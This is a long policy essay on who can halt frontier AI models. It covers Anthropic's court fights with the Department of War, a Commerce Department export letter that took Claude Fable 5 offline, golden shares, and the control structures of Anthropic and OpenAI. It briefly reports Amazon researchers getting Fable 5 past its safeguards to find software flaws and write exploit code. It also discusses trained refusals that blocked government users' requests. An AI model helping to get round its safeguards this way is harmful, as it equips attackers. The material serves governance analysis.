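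### Why Anthropic thought it had no veto

Anthropic replied that it had declined to sell its product for two purposes and had left military decisions to the state. Amodei wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. A general who could not use Claude to choose and attack targets without human involvement could still order the attack by other means.

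Anthropic could also point out that the department had vetted and praised it for two years while both bans were in force. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, and others were available. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

But the department evidently needed time to replace Claude, since it gave its offices 180 days to remove it. A company that is hard to replace quickly has considerable bargaining power over its customer, even if it cannot shut the model off. The best evidence that Anthropic was not using this power to control operations is that it never threatened to withdraw Claude during the talks, as far as the court record shows, and offered an orderly transition instead.

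### Judge Lin's ruling of 27 August

The case before Judge Lin involved Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, which defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Michael had written that Anthropic's contract terms gave it "an operational veto" and so met this definition. Judge Lin disagreed, because the statute is about covert acts and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She saw no basis for suspecting that a company that insisted on a contract clause would sabotage its own model.

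The department had also skipped steps that Congress and its own regulations required. Hegseth asserted that no less intrusive measure would be enough, but the record does not show that he considered any. The regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the department relied on one from Michael.

Judge Lin also found that officials had violated the Constitution in two ways. They had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public, and they had given it no chance to respond before they acted. In her view, Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act undermined his claim that Anthropic was dangerous, since the Act would have treated the company as essential. The two positions barely conflict, because a government can badly need a supplier it distrusts. Michael's email is harder to explain, because the government's lawyers said Anthropic might secretly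 alter a model whatever its contract said, and a new contract would not have removed that risk.

The government admitted that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Its lawyers had already described the formal designation more narrowly, assuring contractors that they could still use Claude for work unconnected with the department, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Judge Lin ruled against all of the government's actions, but rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. She left the department free to stop buying Claude.

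### The appeals court's ruling of 25 September

Hegseth had also acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which sends challenges directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, upheld the department's decision to exclude Claude from its supply chain. Katsas, Rao and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson had refused in April to suspend the exclusion during the case. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the three judges thought the financial risk to one company mattered less than keeping judges out of military procurement during a war.

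The 2018 Act is broader than the statute in Judge Lin's case. Its definition covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a system or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to disrupt or manipulate how it works. The majority found ample support for the department's decision. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and these restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The dispute over the overseas operation had also left the department unsure whether Claude would work as needed.

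| | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Actions under review | The president's order, Hegseth's ban on business and the first designation | Exclusion from the department's supply chain |
| Free speech | Officials retaliated for public criticism | Officials responded to the refusal of an essential contract term |
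| Notice | Anthropic had no chance to respond beforehand | Anthropic had prompt notice and a fair chance to respond |
| Outcome | Anthropic won on most claims | The department won |

The different statutes explain much of the conflict between the rulings, but the judges also disagreed about free speech and notice, even though the facts on those issues largely overlapped. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it did not receive a determination dated 3 March until 19 March.

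The majority also put more weight on what Anthropic trains Claude to refuse, while Judge Lin focused on what Anthropic could do after delivery. She did consider one case in which Claude refused requests, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Anthropic worked with the agency, which was using the commercial version of Claude, to fix the problem.

The majority was right that Claude's training can limit what its users can do. But all the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests, so the same reasoning could justify excluding nearly any of them. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, warns of more uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its interpretation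 even though Congress had explained which threats it had in mind.

Judge Henderson dissented. According to Clearinghouse, she disagreed with the majority about the Act's definition of a supply chain risk. At the hearing in May, she had called Hegseth's decision an overreach, Bloomberg Government reports.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motives, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse bases this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings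 in favour of the executive, a suggestive but small sample.

If both rulings stand, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and out of the work its contractors do for it, but it cannot use the orders that Judge Lin rejected to cut Anthropic off from other federal agencies or from contractors' unrelated business.

### Three meanings of a supplier's veto

Officials used "veto" for at least three different powers. The weakest is the power to refuse a contract, which any seller has. Anthropic could decline to supply future models on the department's terms, but this did not affect the copies already installed or stop the department from buying another company's model for the same job. Such a refusal can block a military operation only if the buyer has no substitute and no way to compel the seller. The department had several substitutes and could at least plausibly threaten to compel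 Anthropic.

Anthropic's contract terms gave it a legal right to forbid two uses of Claude but little ability to prevent them. The right had some of the force of a veto because contractors had agreed to Anthropic's policy and might lose access to Claude if they helped break it, so their lawyers had reason to object. But Anthropic could not see what the Department of War was doing and would probably have learned of a breach only from an insider or a journalist. A company that sues the federal government for breach of contract can also normally win money but not an order to stop the breach.

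Hegseth's phrase about "operational decisions" best fits the third power, which is disabling a system while someone is using it. Anthropic did not have this power over Claude Gov. It does have it over customers of its own online service, because it can close their accounts and its commercial safeguards can sometimes intervene during use. If Anthropic had delivered encrypted weights and kept the key, it could have prevented the department from restarting Claude. The two bans would then have been much more threatening to a commander, even with the same wording.

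A trained refusal does not fit neatly into any of these categories, because the developer decides on it in advance but it takes effect during use. Ending the contract would not remove it. The customer can test a new version for refusals before installing it, and keep an older one if the new one refuses too much. This protects the customer fairly well against refusals that its testers can predict, which probably include most of those a developer openly announces. It protects less well against the hidden changes that the department said it feared, and a customer that keeps rejecting new versions will eventually be using an outdated model.

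## Governments that can block a model they do not own

In its contract dispute with the Department of War, Anthropic could forbid two uses of Claude but could not prevent them. In June 2026, another US government department stopped two Claude models within hours by sending the company a letter.

### Four forms of public veto

A public veto is one that the law gives to a state body. Its four main forms differ in what happens while officials do nothing.

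| Form | If officials do nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | The model stays unreleased | China's registration of AI services for the public |
| Licence for particular users | Those users go without, and others keep access | The American letter of June 2026, as written |
| Order to halt | The model stays in use | An Italian regulator's order in 2023 that led OpenAI to block ChatGPT in Italy for about a month |
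| Court injunction | The model stays in use | The Munich order against OpenAI over song lyrics |

Where a developer needs approval or a licence, an official who never answers the application has in effect refused it. An agency that has to issue an order or go to court will block very little if it is understaffed. An injunction also requires persuading a judge, although American courts can issue a temporary order the same day in an emergency.

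A regulator can reject every version of a model, but it cannot produce one it likes, because only the developer can train the model. It can still influence what the developer does by offering to lift a ban in return for a concession. Suppose a ban costs the developer $10 million a day and the developer expects it to last another 30 days. The developer should accept any demand that costs it less than $300 million, even one the regulator had no legal power to make. If the developer believes the regulator would impose a ban, the regulator may get the concession without imposing one.

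The James Madison Institute, an American think tank, warns that a government with the power to block a model could begin with reasonable safety requests and later use that power to restrict speech. However, a developer can hold out for better terms if blocking the model would also hurt the government, for instance because public hospitals use it.

### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests which might help hackers. A person close to the company, quoted in the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic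 models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, said the government helped test Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud suppliers, then found a way around the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* said the administration tried to get Anthropic to pause the release but failed. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) cites a similar account from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, who said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

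At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce. It required the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The restriction covered foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

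The letter did not forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. A company that had verified citizenship at sign-up could have kept serving Americans.

### What the government feared and what Anthropic disputed

In his letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. The official Axios quoted said access had to stay closed until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within weeks. Sacks said the Amazon method made a cyber weapon usable.

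Anthropic objected that the method was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it argued that applying the same standard to every company "would essentially halt all new model deployments" and complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

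Anthropic later tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report. Several less capable ones, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same exploit demonstration. These were Anthropic's own tests, and officials may have worried about what else the method could unlock. Still, it is hard to see why the demonstration alone justified withdrawing Fable 5 while the other models stayed available. The restriction also fitted the danger poorly because it targeted foreigners, including those who posed little risk, but not American criminals.

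### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a single company to get a licence, effective immediately. BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation about goods and technology that might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. The law firm knows of no earlier case in which these grounds supported a licence requirement for every foreign person.

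The main legal difficulty is that people who use Fable 5 online receive its answers but not the model. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised that remote access to software is not an export if the provider transfers no underlying technology or source code. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that existing law did not cover it.

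Commerce could reply that foreign rivals can copy a model's abilities by training their own on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this argument would be enough. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, the form that computers run, yet the rule on releasing technology to foreigners within the United States does not cover object code.

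Rozenshtein finds the government's legal position plausible, though not secure. The export regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helps someone build a hacking tool might be an export. This argument supports controls on dangerous answers much better than a ban on every answer. The rules apply most easily to a model's weights, but online customers never receive the weights.

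Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that Legion dropped the case once access returned. Spencer Fane represented Legion, so the firm is not a neutral critic of the letter. No court ruled on the government's theory, and Commerce can still try it again.

### What Anthropic promised

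On 26 June Lutnick let selected organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. He withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier. Anthropic says it blocks the Amazon method in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests from programmers. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong.

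Lutnick's letter of 30 June cited Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on how to release present and future models, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic separately promised early access for government testers, dedicated staff and computing power for joint research. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Commerce reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. The letter did not define what would count as a breach or give Anthropic a right to a hearing.

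It is unclear how much of this the government won through the ban. Anthropic had worked with federal agencies on pre-release testing for nearly two years, and it described its promises as a mix of existing work and new proposals. The classifier is the clearest concession. Commerce could not edit Fable 5, but it got Anthropic to change what the model would do for users.

Anthropic had good reason to settle, since it had recently filed for a stock market listing at a valuation above $900 billion. The government also had reason to settle because, as Rozenshtein noted at the time, a long ban could damage confidence in the whole American AI industry.

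### Why other departments did not review the letter

The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review export licence applications alongside Commerce. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter to Anthropic had not gone through this review and did not need to, because "is informed" letters do not require other departments' formal agreement. He said officials had relied on the government's own evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. When asked whether BIS had done this evaluation, he pointed to CAISI.

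Kessler's explanation is convincing for the kind of letter he described, but Lutnick had also relied on the law about emerging technologies. In a letter of 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans asked whether Commerce had followed that law's interagency and public notice process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). If the law required that process, the usual practice for "is informed" letters would not excuse Commerce from following it.

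### Stopping a model through its developer

Anthropic's managers closed the customers' accounts because they, their staff and most of their business were within reach of American courts. The Commerce Department did not own the two models, run the servers or have the passwords needed to shut them down. Its officials had tested the models, but this gave them no way to close accounts.

If Anthropic had refused, the government would have needed prosecutors, a judge or the cloud companies, and the models might have stayed online for days or longer. The episode therefore shows that an American veto works quickly against a company that obeys, but not how well it would work against one that refuses or has already lost custody of the weights.

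| Who has the weights abroad | What the same letter could achieve |
|---|---|
| A cloud company with a readable copy | The developer withdraws its support, and the company may stop if it has business in the United States |
| A cloud company with an encrypted copy | The developer withholds the key, so the model stops at the next restart |
| A ministry with a readable copy on its own machines | The developer sends no new versions, but the existing copy keeps running |
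| People who have downloaded an open-weight model | Probably nothing for the copies they already have |

The United States also claims authority under its export rules over some transfers between or within foreign countries. But a ministry can keep using its copy without transferring anything, and American officials could not easily inspect its server room. In the invented customs dispute, a letter like Lutnick's would end the developer's cooperation, but the ministry could keep using the model if the cloud company in country B had readable weights and was willing to help.

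Foreign users could also turn to another model. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argues that an export control works only on something that "lives in one place". Moonshot AI released a coding version of Kimi K2.7 the week of the ban, and another Chinese company, Z.ai, published the weights of GLM-5.2 days later. Transformer concedes that neither was proven as good as Mythos, so the American ban may have delayed some attackers.

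The ban may also make future ones less effective. According to Lawfare, the Japanese developer Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as free of the risk of export controls, and even Palantir, an American defense contractor, recommended open-weight models to customers who wanted to "control their fate". These sales pitches don't show that many customers left. But Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* reasonably predicts that some governments will choose Chinese suppliers if Washington can cut them off at will, which would leave fewer customers that an American letter can affect.

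### A voluntary framework with a threat behind it

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order requires officials to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

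The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement for new models. Just Security, a legal website, argues that the president could not have created one without authority from Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the voluntary design leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part.

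In practice, declining may be difficult. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. In July CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), citing two unnamed people, reported that the administration had begun deciding which organisations could use the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen the members of their own cybersecurity programmes, but *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the government now had to approve these lists.

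A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account that it restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations after government approval. However, Mythos 5 was under export controls at the time, so its case does not prove that every new model needs permission.

The best evidence of pressure is Kessler's statement to Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the path in the executive order. A developer that ignores the framework breaks no law, but it may get a letter like the one Anthropic received.

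Officials finished the White House framework for testing AI models in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still secret in October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and who had seen it. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wants it published. Large companies had read it, but the administration had left most open-source developers out of the preview.

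The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had made a similar argument in June, so the president's opponents are not the only critics. "De facto licensing" fairly describes the pressure on the largest developers, but an ordinary licensing system would have published criteria and usually a right of appeal. A secret voluntary process has neither, and a company that feels coerced has no formal refusal to challenge in court.

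The framework may also miss the models that are hardest to stop after release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported in August that the plan would exempt some open models. Since nobody can recall published weights, a review before release is the best chance to prevent harm. An exemption makes sense only if the exempt models are too weak to be dangerous.

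The government has also sought promises about safety inside the companies. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment to internal controls and independent audits. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as self-regulation. On 3 December, company representatives and the president's AI task force agreed on deadlines, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) reports that the companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and have January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. The accord is not legally binding and does not give the auditors a public veto.

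### Asking a judge to block a model

Anthropic does not oppose government vetoes in general. Days before Lutnick's letter, Dario Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block models that pose unacceptable risks, based on outside assessments and with safeguards against political favouritism.

*Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a more detailed proposal, which Anthropic made in a letter of 15 October to Newsom, the governor of California. Independent evaluators would report risks to the state's attorney general, who could go to court if a catastrophe seemed possible in the near term. A judge could then forbid the company to release the model, use it internally or develop it further.

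Newsom had also asked whether the law should require developers to be able to switch off their models. Anthropic agreed that leading companies should have this ability, but warned that a law that covered only shutdowns could give false comfort. It preferred narrower measures, such as stopping one AI agent or cutting off one customer. The Fable 5 dispute supports this preference, since a classifier targeting one method of attack eventually replaced a worldwide shutdown.

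Requiring a court order would address most of Anthropic's complaints about June. The government would have to present evidence, the developer could reply, and a judge would decide. On the public evidence, Commerce would probably have failed to prove a near-term risk of catastrophe from Fable 5, so the test Anthropic proposed would probably have favored the company. But the proposal goes further than Lutnick's letter, which did not stop Americans at the company from using or developing the models.

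Some critics think Anthropic's approach would make it too hard for governments to block a model. The company has also circulated a draft federal bill that would require the government to show a court that a catastrophic risk is imminent. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Their concern is reasonable, because evidence of imminent danger may arrive only after a model is in wide use or someone has copied its weights.

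Others do not want the government to have another way to block models. In its recommendations to Newsom, OpenAI supported shutdown controls and auditors inside companies, but not court orders against risky models. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that the state's existing power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and threatens protected speech. Requiring officials to go before a judge would meet part of that objection, but only if the requirement replaced letters like Lutnick's. If Congress left the export powers as they are, officials who expected to lose in court could still send a letter.

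## Golden shares, purpose trusts and special voting rights

The Commerce Department acted from outside the developer when it stopped two Claude models. Shares with special rights let people restrain a developer from inside. An ordinary share gives its owner part of the company's profits and usually a matching part of the votes. A company's charter, the document that contains its basic rules, can separate profits from votes, so that one share that pays nothing carries more votes than billions of others combined.

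Special rights can include three different powers. The power to appoint directors gives its holder influence over who makes decisions, but directors use their own judgment once in office. A right of consent to listed acts, such as moving the headquarters, is a veto over those acts and removes them from ordinary owners' residual control. A power to halt a product acts directly on what the company makes or sells, and few charters grant it.

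### Britain's £1 shares

When Margaret Thatcher's government sold state companies in the 1980s, it wanted to prevent unwelcome takeovers without remaining a large shareholder. It kept a single share with a face value of £1, which became known as a golden share, in each of several companies, including Britoil, Jaguar and Rolls-Royce. Jaguar's rules, for example, barred anyone from owning more than 15% of the company until the end of 1990, and only the government could lift the limit early.

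The British government gave up its golden share in Jaguar in October 1989, when Ford and General Motors were both interested in the company, and Ford bought it for £1.6 billion. At Britoil, an oil producer, the golden share let ministers outvote all other shareholders if anyone tried to take control. When BP made a bid in December 1987, the Treasury threatened to use the share, but two months later it accepted the takeover in return for promises that included keeping work in Glasgow.

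### What the EU court accepted

Golden shares discourage investors from other countries, so they conflicted with EU rules on the free movement of capital. In June 2002 the Court of Justice ruled against France, which required investors to get a minister's approval before their stakes in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine passed certain thresholds. French law did not specify when the minister could refuse. The court rejected Portugal's approval system on similar grounds.

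On the same day, the European Court of Justice accepted Belgium's golden shares in two gas companies. Belgian ministers could oppose only certain decisions, mainly about strategic assets such as pipelines. They had to act within a short time limit and give reasons that a court could review.

In 2003 the European Court of Justice ruled against Britain over its share in BAA, the airport operator, despite Britain's argument that it was only using rights available to any private shareholder. In 2007 the court also ruled against parts of Germany's Volkswagen law, including public authorities' right to appoint supervisory board members. A European government that wanted a golden share in an AI developer could therefore more easily defend a right to oppose the sale of a particular data centre than a right to approve every large investor.

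### China's 1% stakes

Chinese state funds buy small stakes, usually about 1%, in the operating subsidiaries of media and internet companies. Officials call these stakes special management shares. In 2021 a company owned by three state bodies bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors. State investors have taken similar stakes in subsidiaries of Weibo and Alibaba.

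One director out of three cannot win a vote alone. But Chinese regulators already have broad powers to remove content and punish companies, so a director's main value to them is probably early information and the chance to object before a product launches.

### The U.S. Steel share

Nippon Steel, a Japanese company, bought U.S. Steel in June 2025 for about $14.9 billion. To win approval, the companies gave the American government a single preferred share that pays no dividends. The government can appoint one independent director, and U.S. Steel needs its consent to:

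- move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or change its name
- move its legal home out of the United States
- transfer production or jobs abroad
- reduce or delay the investments that Nippon Steel promised
- close or idle plants before agreed dates, apart from ordinary temporary shutdowns
- make certain acquisitions or changes in where it buys raw materials.

While Donald Trump is president, he or someone he chooses gives or refuses consent. The Treasury and Commerce departments take over that role when he leaves office.

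The share affected a company decision within three months. In September 2025 U.S. Steel told workers in Granite City, Illinois, that their plant would stop processing steel slabs in November, although it would keep paying them. Lutnick reportedly told the company's chief executive that Trump would use the share to block the plan. U.S. Steel reversed its decision without a formal refusal from Trump.

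In this case the government used its veto to keep a steel plant running. It had time to object because a plant takes weeks to wind down and its workers notice. An AI developer can retire a model or publish its weights in minutes, so a similar veto would be useful only if the developer also had to give notice well in advance.

### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had closed its initial public offering of 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each, about $93.5 billion in total. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with American regulators in October, describes five classes of common stock.

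| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Business partners | None, unless the law requires them | The same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
| F | A company that belongs to the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
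| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | None |

The trust chooses four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the founders can normally choose the other three. Wise (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO Live* that nobody will be able to outvote the seven co-founders, which is true of general shareholder votes. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that it would be a mistake to add the trust's power and the founders' power together as if they were percentages of one vote.

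The founders' voting power far exceeds their economic stake in the company. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares and that 846.8 million Class N shares make up about 5% of the company. The Class N figures imply roughly 17 billion shares in all, so the seven founders would own about a tenth of Anthropic, or about 2% if they carry out their pledges to give away 80% of their equity. The Class F share would still carry 50.1% of the vote, even if Anthropic issued more stock.

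They also hold some of the votes in the remaining 49.9% through their own Class A shares. Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities under two irrevocable agreements, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

Public shareholders have the most influence when the founders disagree. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. Suppose three founders support a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains. If 60% of Class A votes favour the proposal, 60% of the Class F votes do too, and it passes.

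The Class F share lapses if fewer than three of the seven founders are with the company for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that the board then divides into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which slows a hostile takeover. The trust's share has no end date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

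### How to change or overrule the trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, which serves a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries. Its purpose, like Anthropic's, is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can sue trustees who neglect their interests, but a purpose trust needs someone else to enforce it.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a forum post, quotes John Morley and other lawyers who helped design the trust. They wrote that Anthropic could enforce the trust's terms, and so could groups of stockholders that had held enough equity for long enough. Those parties might sue trustees who blocked too much, though they have much less reason to sue trustees who let a profitable but dangerous model through.

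Anthropic wrote in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that it expected the trustees to make most changes to the trust jointly with either the board or the other stockholders. But a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would grow as the trust gained power over the board. Anthropic justified this override by calling the trust an experiment that might need correcting.

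For years, outsiders could not check the details. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) noted in early October that the company's charter allowed Class T stock to become ordinary stock only with the trust's consent. It inferred that any way around the trustees must be in the trust agreement, which was then secret. Three weeks later, Anthropic published that agreement as an exhibit to its S-1, along with the founders' agreement.

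Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. To do so, the founders would have to persuade a large part of their staff, which is a real obstacle. This requirement protects less well against commercial pressure, because many employees also own ordinary shares and might lose money if the trust delayed a model. According to Rijo, employees who join a competitor lose their Class E stock, so a rival cannot gather these votes by hiring Anthropic's staff.

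### Who could stop a Claude release

If Amodei wanted to release a new model that the trustees thought was too dangerous, they could not forbid it directly. Popular AI notes that the S-1 gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to block important decisions, but its clearest way to do so is through the board. Under the charter that loops examined, Anthropic had to tell the trust in advance about certain acts, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. Advance notice gives the trustees time to act through their directors, but is not itself a veto.

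The four directors whom the trust elects could order Amodei to wait, and the trustees could replace any who refused. This takes time, and all four must agree, since the other three directors might side with Amodei. One of the four seats became empty in May and was still empty in early October. At the time, the charter gave the chief executive the deciding vote in a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so Amodei could have decided a three-to-three split over a release.

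If Amodei wanted to hold the model back and the trust's four directors wanted to release it, he could delay the release as chief executive until the board overruled or replaced him. The founders' 50.1% would not directly protect his job, because boards appoint chief executives. But if the board dismissed him, the other founders and much of the staff might try to overrule the trust or leave.

| Who wants to stop the release | What they can do | What might defeat them |
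|---|---|---|
| The chief executive | Decline to release the model | A board majority that overrules or replaces him |
| The trustees | Appoint directors who will stop it | An empty seat, a director who disagrees, or the founders and employees together |
| The other founders | Persuade the chief executive, or win over a trust-appointed director to join their three | The trust's four directors, if they stay united |
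| Public shareholders | Vote for a proposal, sell their shares or sue | The Class F vote, or a judge who defers to the board |

A lawsuit would be a weak tool. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Delaware law lets shareholders of a listed company sue over this balance if together they own 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At $83 a share, about 24,100 shares would be enough. But judges generally accept the balance that informed and disinterested directors strike, and people who own no shares cannot bring this kind of case.

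The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Even so, it is unclear who makes the final decision on a dangerous model. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier said he had seen no explicit mandate that such decisions go to the board. In ordinary circumstances, management probably decides, and anyone who objects has to organise a board majority before the release date.

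### OpenAI's more explicit power to halt

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. Stokel-Walker reports that the Foundation owns 26% of the business and can appoint and remove every director. Other shareholders could normally outvote an owner with 26%, so the Foundation's power over the board depends on special rights, which OpenAI confirmed in a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general.

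The memorandum also covers the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can require changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. On safety and security questions, the directors of the business must put the mission first and disregard shareholders' profits, whereas Anthropic's directors must weigh both.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, an internal advisory group assesses a model and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. That decision stands unless the committee intervenes. The committee therefore needs to learn of a problem early, and much of its information has to come from the company it oversees.

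If Altman wanted to release a model and the committee objected, the committee would have the better legal position. Ordinary shareholders could not remove the committee. Altman's best hope would be to persuade the Foundation's board, many of whose members are also directors of the business. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that for such people "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

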